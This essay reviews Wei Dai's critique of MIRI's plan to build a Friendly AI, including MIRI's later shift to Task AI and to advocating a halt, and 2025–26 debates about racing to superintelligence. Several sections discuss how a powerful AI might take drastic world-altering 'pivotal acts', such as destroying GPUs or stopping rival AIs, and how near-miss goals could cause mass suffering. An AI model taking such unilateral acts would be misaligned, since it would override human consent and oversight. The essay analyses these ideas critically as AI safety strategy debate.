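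In September 2013, Muehlhauser defended the technical work in the comments on Dai's older post about the team's sanity. He already thought it unlikely that a non-profit would build Friendly AI first, so he argued for the work's other benefits, including the information it would produce. By trying to solve the problems, MIRI would learn how hard the mathematics and the philosophy were, which parts it could hand to a company like Google, and which were dangerous enough to keep secret. He compared this to a new business that has to start building its product because it can learn only so much from analysis. According to Open Philanthropy's transcript, he made the same point in October, saying that certain strategic insights would come only from doing Friendly AI research.

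Dai asked what MIRI had learned. Muehlhauser answered "very little", explaining that the work had only just begun. Dai concluded that this was an inefficient way to get information, especially if the work also did harm.

Dai wanted more public research on strategy instead. Muehlhauser said that Yudkowsky and Shulman had known many of the relevant arguments for five years or more without writing them down, and that paying people to interview them had mostly failed. Dai found this crazy, and Muehlhauser did not disagree. Dai suggested encouraging outsiders to work on strategy in public, even if they repeated much of what insiders knew, because nobody outside could check arguments that existed only in a few people's heads. His case for this was good, and it did not depend on any view about how hard philosophy is.

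### An almost-Friendly AI

Muehlhauser also asked whether Dai would prefer an AI with 120 points of safety effort in it to one with 40. Dai said this was not clear. An AI that is indifferent to people, and whose only goal is to make paperclips, may kill everyone, but it has no reason to create suffering. An AI with almost the right goals has goals about minds and what they experience, so a small error might lead it to create minds that suffer, on an enormous scale. In Dai's terms, bad goals are closer to good ones "in design space" than indifferent goals are.

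Muehlhauser accepted this. He thought the key question was how much an attempt at Friendly AI would raise the chance of such an outcome, and what trade-off people were willing to accept. In a rough calculation, the indifferent AI counts as zero, a good outcome as 1 and the terrible outcome as −*B*. If the attempt turns indifferent outcomes into good ones with probability *g* and into terrible ones with probability *b*, it is worth making only if *g* is greater than *b* times *B*. For someone who sets *B* at 10, the attempt must add more than ten percentage points to the chance of a good outcome for each point it adds to the chance of a terrible one. Nobody in the exchange had numbers for *g* or *b*. Muehlhauser thought that working towards Friendly AI would reveal more about them than any other research, and he did not expect Yudkowsky to go ahead if evidence of danger kept growing.

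Dai worried less about Yudkowsky than about the other people MIRI was drawing into problems that it believed were safe to discuss in public. Some of them would care only about the technical puzzles, publish interesting papers and attract more people like themselves. If MIRI later decided that the attempt was too dangerous, Dai asked, "how do you get everyone to stop?" Muehlhauser did not answer the question in the thread, but he said he now understood the concern and passed on Yudkowsky's suggestion that the three of them discuss it in person. Shulman had said that a small team could abandon an unsafe design. Even then, the team could not take back what it had already published.

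### Did MIRI's mathematics speed up AI?

Dai's worry about lost time rested partly on the claim that MIRI's research would help people build any advanced AI, friendly or not. According to a comment under his earlier post *Some Thoughts on Singularity Strategies* (2011), metaethics looked "single use" because it mattered only for a good AI, while logical uncertainty looked "dual use", as did decision theory to a lesser extent. Logical uncertainty is the study of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements one has not yet proved or disproved.

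In 2013 another commenter questioned whether this applied to MIRI's work on reflection, or how an AI can reason about itself and the successors it builds. That work seemed more useful for keeping an AI's goals stable than for making it intelligent.

Nate Soares, who succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director, conceded part of the point when Dai raised it with him in 2015. Soares said that a good theory of logical uncertainty was quite likely to bring advanced AI closer. He accepted this because he would rather have ten years and systems built on solid theory than twenty years that produced "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches". He expected almost all the default paths to end in unfriendly AI anyway, so the research would mostly make some bad outcomes happen sooner while making a few good ones possible.

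With deep learning, engineers made AI far more capable by training large neural networks on large amounts of data, and they did not need a theory of logical uncertainty. So the theorems probably sped up AI much less than Dai had feared, and they did not provide the solid foundations that Soares hoped for. In the later discussion about neural networks, Dai described MIRI as betting on the small chance that its unusual approach would be much easier or better than the mainstream one, which looked increasingly unlikely. His point about attracting people holds up better, because MIRI can get researchers and founders interested in AGI even if they never use its mathematics.

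### Smarter people first

In 2011, Dai had proposed an alternative strategy of making people smarter before anyone built advanced AI. He thought humans were at best barely smart enough to build an unfriendly superintelligence, and argued that it would be surprising if they were also smart enough to build a friendly one. He suggested using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, and trying to delay AI until they had grown up. Drugs, brain surgery and brain emulation were other routes to greater intelligence.

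Dai gave several reasons to prefer intelligence augmentation. It consists mostly of ordinary scientific and engineering problems, which people are fairly good at solving and can solve faster with more money. They do not have to get everything right the first time. If augmentation went badly, human values would still probably have some influence on the future. He also noted that a friendly AI must be at least as hard to build as an unfriendly one, while nobody knew whether augmentation was harder than either.

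Yudkowsky had defended the opposite order in an earlier essay, which the discussion under Dai's post quotes at length. He wrote that if AI turned out to be far harder than augmentation, working on Friendly AI would do no harm, because the augmented people would arrive first anyway. If AI was easier, waiting could be fatal. Dai pointed out that this leaves out the case where unfriendly AI is about as hard as augmentation and Friendly AI is much harder. Work on Friendly AI would then take resources from augmentation and make it more likely that unfriendly AI came first.

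Muehlhauser wrote up some quick thoughts soon after the September exchange. He believed that people with IQs of 130 to 170 could work out Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they worked on the right problems and were not racing anyone. If they failed, he expected the cause to be a lack of rationality and philosophical skill, and he was not confident that these kept improving above an IQ of about 140. Augmentation would also speed up science in general, including AI, and he leaned towards thinking that slower economic growth gave Friendly AI a better chance. He thought it would be "awfully hard" to restrict the technology to safety researchers, but suggested this might work if the technique also carried a 10 percent risk of cancer, so that only the most committed would use it.

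A commenter thought that asking whether a team with an IQ of 150 could build a Friendly AI was less important than asking how often it would wrongly believe it had succeeded, compared with a team at 200. Such false confidence was Dai's original fear, and it is the best argument for augmentation. But Muehlhauser's doubt about philosophical skill is serious, and Dai's own evidence supports it. The people who devised Bayesian decision theory and Solomonoff induction were extremely intelligent, but they missed the flaws in their ideas. Dai had no comparable evidence that more intelligence would prevent such mistakes.

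Timing was an even bigger problem, because Dai's proposal needed a delay of several decades to be any use. A child born through embryo selection in 2014 would be twelve in 2026, and companies have not put off building advanced AI until such children grow up. A delay of several decades would also have given ordinary philosophers more time. Soares told Dai in 2015 that he strongly supported attempts at the global coordination needed for such a delay, but that building an aligned AI looked slightly more promising to him.

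## What happened to the plan, and how has the critique held up?

MIRI never built a Friendly AI. In the decade after Dai's post, its leaders lowered their goal to a more limited kind of AI, then lost faith in their main line of research, and in 2023 turned to trying to persuade governments to stop everyone from building smarter-than-human AI. They never had a design they might have launched, so nobody has tested Dai's prediction about what they would do with one. But the reasons they gave for each change are relevant to his argument.

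### From a sovereign AI to a Task AI

MIRI's researchers later called the kind of Friendly AI planned in 2013 a sovereign AI, meaning one that acts on its own judgement to bring about good long-term outcomes. Around 2015 Yudkowsky began to favour a Task AI, a powerful AI that only carries out particular tasks set by its operators. They would use it for a pivotal act, one large intervention meant to end the period in which someone could build a catastrophic AI. Yudkowsky's examples included copying human minds into computers and running them at high speed, and preventing anyone else from creating a hostile superintelligence. By late 2017 this was MIRI's public strategy. A careful project would build the least capable AI that could end the danger, and humanity would then have a stable period to think about the long run.

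This change answers part of Dai's argument. He had worried that philosophical mistakes in a sovereign AI would become permanent. People who use a Task AI can leave most of the philosophy for later, much as Christiano had proposed. In 2025 Dai said he would press the point about metaethics a bit less against a Task AI, though such a system would still depend on a decision theory. His main objection was that he knew of no good task. People at MIRI had talked about melting all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI, but Dai expected everyone to start making new ones the next day.

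A Task AI also gives its operators more power. Yudkowsky conceded in his article on the idea that a Task AI would tempt its users as long as they had it, while a sovereign would tempt its makers mainly during development.

### The halt

In 2017 MIRI moved its main effort from pure mathematics to a new research programme that involved much more engineering. In November 2018 Soares announced that MIRI would keep most new results private by default, partly because they might help other people build more capable AI. The policy partly addressed Dai's complaint that MIRI could not take back what it published, but it also left fewer outsiders able to find mistakes.

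Soares reported in December 2020 that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI spent the next two years looking for something better. In January 2024 Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, said that MIRI had changed its strategy during 2023. Its first priority was now an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Public communication would support that goal, and technical research would likely come third.

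Bourgon gave two reasons. MIRI's staff had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and the public and policymakers had listened to MIRI's warnings more than the staff expected. Yudkowsky's article in *Time*, for example, was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Bourgon still thought the policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to than the other plans he knew of.

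Soares in 2020 and Bourgon in 2024 blamed technical difficulty and lack of time. Neither credited Dai or mentioned philosophy's record. MIRI still ended up close to Dai's position. Bourgon wanted the halt to last until humanity's "justified confidence" in its understanding had drastically changed, and he reported that Yudkowsky and Soares now thought people should enhance human intelligence before attempting alignment. Dai had proposed much the same order in 2011. Because the reasons differ, a technical breakthrough would weaken MIRI's case for waiting but leave most of Dai's intact.

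MIRI has since kept to this course. In November 2025 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted a treaty for MIRI's Technical Governance Team in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The team described the treaty as centred on limiting the scale of AI training and restricting certain research. In May 2026 MIRI wrote that if anyone built a superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". In June it launched a news channel about AI, and in *Announcing: AI StopWatch* it also reported six new governance papers. In October it updated a memo on China's willingness to negotiate.

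### Dai's case in 2025

In *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (December 2025), Dai argued that the plan was bad even if alignment was easy, and that people could have known this at the time. He was replying to a defence that someone might make today, that nobody in 2013 could have known how hard alignment would be, so the plan was worth trying in case alignment turned out to be easy. He gave five reasons for his view.

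1. MIRI was relying on its own untested metaethics.
2. A small team was unlikely to find every illegible safety problem in time. This is Dai's term for a danger that decision-makers do not recognise or understand, and so do not wait to solve before they deploy an AI.
3. Success would have given a small group the power to alter or destroy the world.
4. Most people would not have trusted MIRI with this power if they had known about the plan, so MIRI would have had to act without their consent.
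5. The plan predictably encouraged others, such as DeepMind and OpenAI, to join the race, and made it harder for anyone calling for a pause to get attention or money.

The second reason raises the same dilemma as the 2013 post: a cautious team would never launch, so the plan was pointless, and a team that did launch would be reckless.

The list makes a broader case than Dai's 2013 critique. Its third and fourth reasons would apply even to a team that got its philosophy exactly right. They also don't depend on how hard alignment is, which is why Dai wanted people to stop resting the whole case for caution on technical difficulty. MIRI now takes the question of power seriously too. In an interview on the Clearer Thinking podcast, Bourgon discussed who should be trusted to steer a superintelligence even if someone had solved alignment.

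### Rolling your own

Dai had explained the first reason a few weeks earlier, in *Please, Don't Roll Your Own Metaethics* (2025). The title adapts a rule from cryptography, "don't roll your own crypto", which tells programmers to use established algorithms instead of inventing new ones. As an intern at a large software company, Dai had to review a random number generator that a confident colleague in another department had designed for a product. Dai had no experience with that kind of cryptography, but he quickly found a way to predict the generator's output, and the colleague abandoned the design. He wrote that such experiences are so common that cryptographers learn not to trust their own confidence.

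Philosophers rarely get such a lesson. Dai could show that an idea had a strange implication, but its supporter could always accept the implication. Yet a philosophical mistake may do just as much harm. Dai argued that an AI that follows human values may be aiming at the wrong thing if there are objective moral truths, and that an AI told to discover and obey such truths could be disastrous if there are none.

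One commenter objected that the rule suits software engineers but not cryptographers, who have to invent new algorithms for everyone else. Dai had anticipated this in a footnote, where he said he was happy for people to think up new metaethical ideas as long as they did not build highly consequential systems that depended on them.

Another commenter saw a bigger gap in the comparison. A programmer who obeys the rule can use a well-tested library, but metaethics has none. Dai agreed that no such library exists, and first suggested designing AI so that the outcome would be good, or at least acceptable, under every metaethical position that people now find plausible. People could also try to solve metaphilosophy, the question of how philosophical reasoning works, in the hope of an answer that everyone would accept after long review. If both looked too hard, he said, researchers should tell their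 bosses and governments so, and support a pause. Dai's position is consistent, but it makes his rule far more demanding than the original, because a programmer who obeys the original can still ship the product.

### A proof that failed

Dai also wrote that cryptographers had sometimes deployed algorithms with published security proofs, only to discover years later that the proofs rested on a wrong assumption. He named no example, but OCB2, an encryption method meant to hide a message and reveal any tampering, is close to what he described. OCB2 appeared at a leading conference in 2004 with a security proof and became part of an international standard in 2009.

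Inoue and Minematsu (2018), in *Cryptanalysis of OCB2*, showed how to forge messages that the recipient would accept as genuine. An attacker needed to see only one encrypted message and know almost all of its contents. They confirmed the attack on OCB2's reference code. At first the messages still seemed to be secret, but Inoue, Iwata and colleagues (2019) broke their secrecy too, in a longer paper with the same title.

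The proof had a common two-step form. It first replaced a component of the scheme with an ideal version and argued that no attacker could notice the difference, then showed that the scheme was secure with the ideal version. But the real component is safe only under certain restrictions on its use, which OCB2 sometimes violated, so the first step failed, as Minematsu later explained in a talk. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2018) called the story "terrifying".

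The successor, OCB3, had a smaller problem of the same kind. Each encryption uses a number called a nonce that must not repeat, and the proof relied on an unstated condition that could fail when nonces were short. According to *A weakness in OCB3 used with short nonces*, users could then lose both secrecy and protection against forgery until they changed the key.

Nobody announced the attack on OCB2 for fourteen years, although the proof was public and cryptographers build reputations by breaking things. A closed team in a hurry would have had neither the outside scrutiny nor the same incentive to find errors. But OCB2 was chosen as an example because it failed, and many other schemes with proofs remain unbroken. It shows that expert review can miss a fatal error for a long time, but it is little evidence of how often this happens. The error was also easy to confirm once found, because anyone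 could test whether the forgery worked. There may be no such test for a philosophical assumption, in which case the problem Dai worried about is worse than the cryptographic case suggests.

### Would thorough checking be enough?

In the comments on Dai's December post, one commenter said that a team should go ahead, even with something like burning all the GPUs, if it had a real solution, had "triple quadruple checked everything" and had worked out governance in a sane and moral way. Dai answered that nobody could trust the checks of a small team that wanted speed and secrecy. He also asked what the sane and moral process was and whether anyone had written it down.

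The commenter thought the comparison with cryptography proved too much, because experts can build systems that are probably secure against known classes of attack even though many amateurs are wrongly sure of their own ciphers. Dai said he would be more comfortable, though still worried about unknown problems, if thousands of world-class researchers had examined the design over years or decades, as happens with public encryption standards. MIRI's plan did not include any comparable review.

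Dai and the commenter ended closer together than they began. Both thought Yudkowsky had been overconfident and that nobody knew how to meet the very high standard required to launch an AGI. They still disagreed about how overconfident he had been, and about how far a team could lower the standard in desperate circumstances. The commenter thought that nobody should build AGI, but that if someone was about to do it anyway, building an aligned one first might be right. Dai would not endorse even this, because people tend to see themselves as careful and others as reckless.

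### A bad plan compared with what?

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who was partly playing devil's advocate, made the most important objection. He had understood the case for MIRI's plan to be that it was very bad but every other plan was worse. If so, listing the plan's faults does not refute it, and Dai needed to compare it with an alternative. Byrnes thought the first four faults were unavoidable because someone would eventually build superintelligence, and even a large international project would probably use untested metaethics, overlook illegible problems and put a few people close to enormous power.

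Dai conceded that his post should have named an alternative, and pointed to his old proposal to enhance human intelligence while trying to delay AI. Byrnes doubted that this would help. Most existing geniuses do not work on AI safety, and he thought they had done more to advance unfriendly AI than friendly AI, so more geniuses might bring the same outcome sooner.

Byrnes was right to ask for a comparison, but the answer depends on how far a careful team can trust its estimate of its own chances. In an invented example, there is a 40 percent chance of a long pause, and a pause leads to a good outcome 80 percent of the time. Without a pause, a careless developer gets a good outcome 10 percent of the time, so the overall chance of a good outcome is 38 percent. If a careful team would get there first and succeed 30 percent of the time, and its efforts do not affect the pause, the overall chance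 rises to 50 percent. The team is then worth having unless it cuts the chance of a pause below 16 percent. But if the team overrates itself and would really succeed only 15 percent of the time, cutting the chance of a pause from 40 to 35 percent makes the overall chance slightly lower than it would be without the team.

Dai's fifth reason, that the plan contributed to the AI race and crowded out calls for a pause, matters a great deal but has the weakest evidence. Dai cited an article reporting that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and that Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. Byrnes replied that this was an effect of talking about AI and bringing people together, which MIRI could have done without planning to build anything. He doubted that Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, had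 started DeepMind to beat MIRI, and guessed that Hassabis expected MIRI to fail at building powerful AI.

Byrnes's distinction is sound, and it is awkward for Dai, who in 2004 urged the institute to put more resources into "highlighting the dangers of unsafe AI". When another commenter asked for evidence that MIRI's plan had caused others to join the race, nobody in the thread offered any. Yudkowsky's part in DeepMind's early history is good evidence that the institute's activities helped a future rival, but not that its plan to build Friendly AI did.

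### Did MIRI do what Shulman predicted?

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong and had spent several hours a week with MIRI researchers for about a decade, questioned whether MIRI had mainly planned to build a world-altering AI. As he remembered it, the researchers wanted to make technical progress on alignment, create a large public field that could help, and improve the judgement of the people who would make the big decisions about AGI. He objected to Dai's original wording, which said the plan was to "take over the world", and Dai changed it.

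Others cited older evidence, including a video online by 2011 in which Yudkowsky explained that someone had to build a Friendly AI and added, "'Someone' is us." Jessica Taylor, who had worked at MIRI, recalled discussions there about which pivotal acts would be large enough, though she thought it unclear to what extent MIRI meant to carry one out itself. Habryka saw a huge difference between planning to carry out such an act and advising whoever was going to build AGI anyway. Dai suggested that people at MIRI had different intentions, and that Yudkowsky was both the most eager to build something and the most influential. This fits the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser in 2013. After rereading the old posts, Habryka was more convinced that the debate about going ahead and building Friendly AI had been real.

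He also thought Shulman's prediction that a small team could stop had held up "pretty well". MIRI did confidential research, possibly to build an aligned AI, then concluded that it would not work and changed direction.

MIRI deserves some credit for this. In 2012 Dai had feared that researchers would be unwilling to abandon years of theory, and Soares and Yudkowsky did so publicly. But Shulman's prediction was about a harder test, in which a team must give up a design that seems to work because it might contain an error. MIRI never produced such a design, and even an overconfident team will usually stop when nothing works. If a disciplined team would have stopped in MIRI's position 99 percent of the time and an overconfident one 80 percent, someone who began undecided between the two should now be only about 55 percent sure that MIRI was disciplined.

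Dai thought it was lucky that Yudkowsky's ideas were so far from working, because if they had almost worked, MIRI would have had "a high chance of destroying the world". Nothing that happened at MIRI can confirm this either. Dai based this view on his judgement that Yudkowsky was overconfident about philosophy, and on Yudkowsky's apparent willingness to solve the philosophical problems alone if he had to.

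### The same dispute in 2026

The idea that a careful group should reach superintelligence first has outlasted MIRI's plan. The writer Scott Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, preferred a long global pause but wanted a fallback in case nobody could arrange one. In his fallback, the AI companies that care most about alignment stay in the lead, stop just short of superintelligence, and use the time they have gained to do safety research with help from very advanced AIs. They release their system at the last moment before a less careful rival catches up. Alexander called this dangerous but found it hard to think of a better plan without a pause, which is the same argument Byrnes made.

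In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin objected that the plan amounts to saying that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it faster. Dai had made the same complaint about people's tendency to trust themselves.

Alexander's plan answers Dai's dilemma openly. The company launches without full confidence because it expects its rival to do worse. He imagined leads of two or six months. Human reviewers could not do much philosophy in that time, so the plan depends on whether the AIs can. In a 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Dai discussed whether people must solve metaphilosophy before they can trust AIs with questions about the long-run future, and whether AIs' philosophical and strategic competence will lag dangerously behind their skill at coding, mathematics and science.

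A similar argument applies to the timing of a pause. Someone suggested to Dai that a pause would be far more useful once AI could help solve the remaining problems. Dai asked why there could be only one pause. An early one could create the institutions and the precedent for a later one. He expected later pauses to be much easier if the early one lasted until people could build aligned AIs with good philosophical and strategic judgement.
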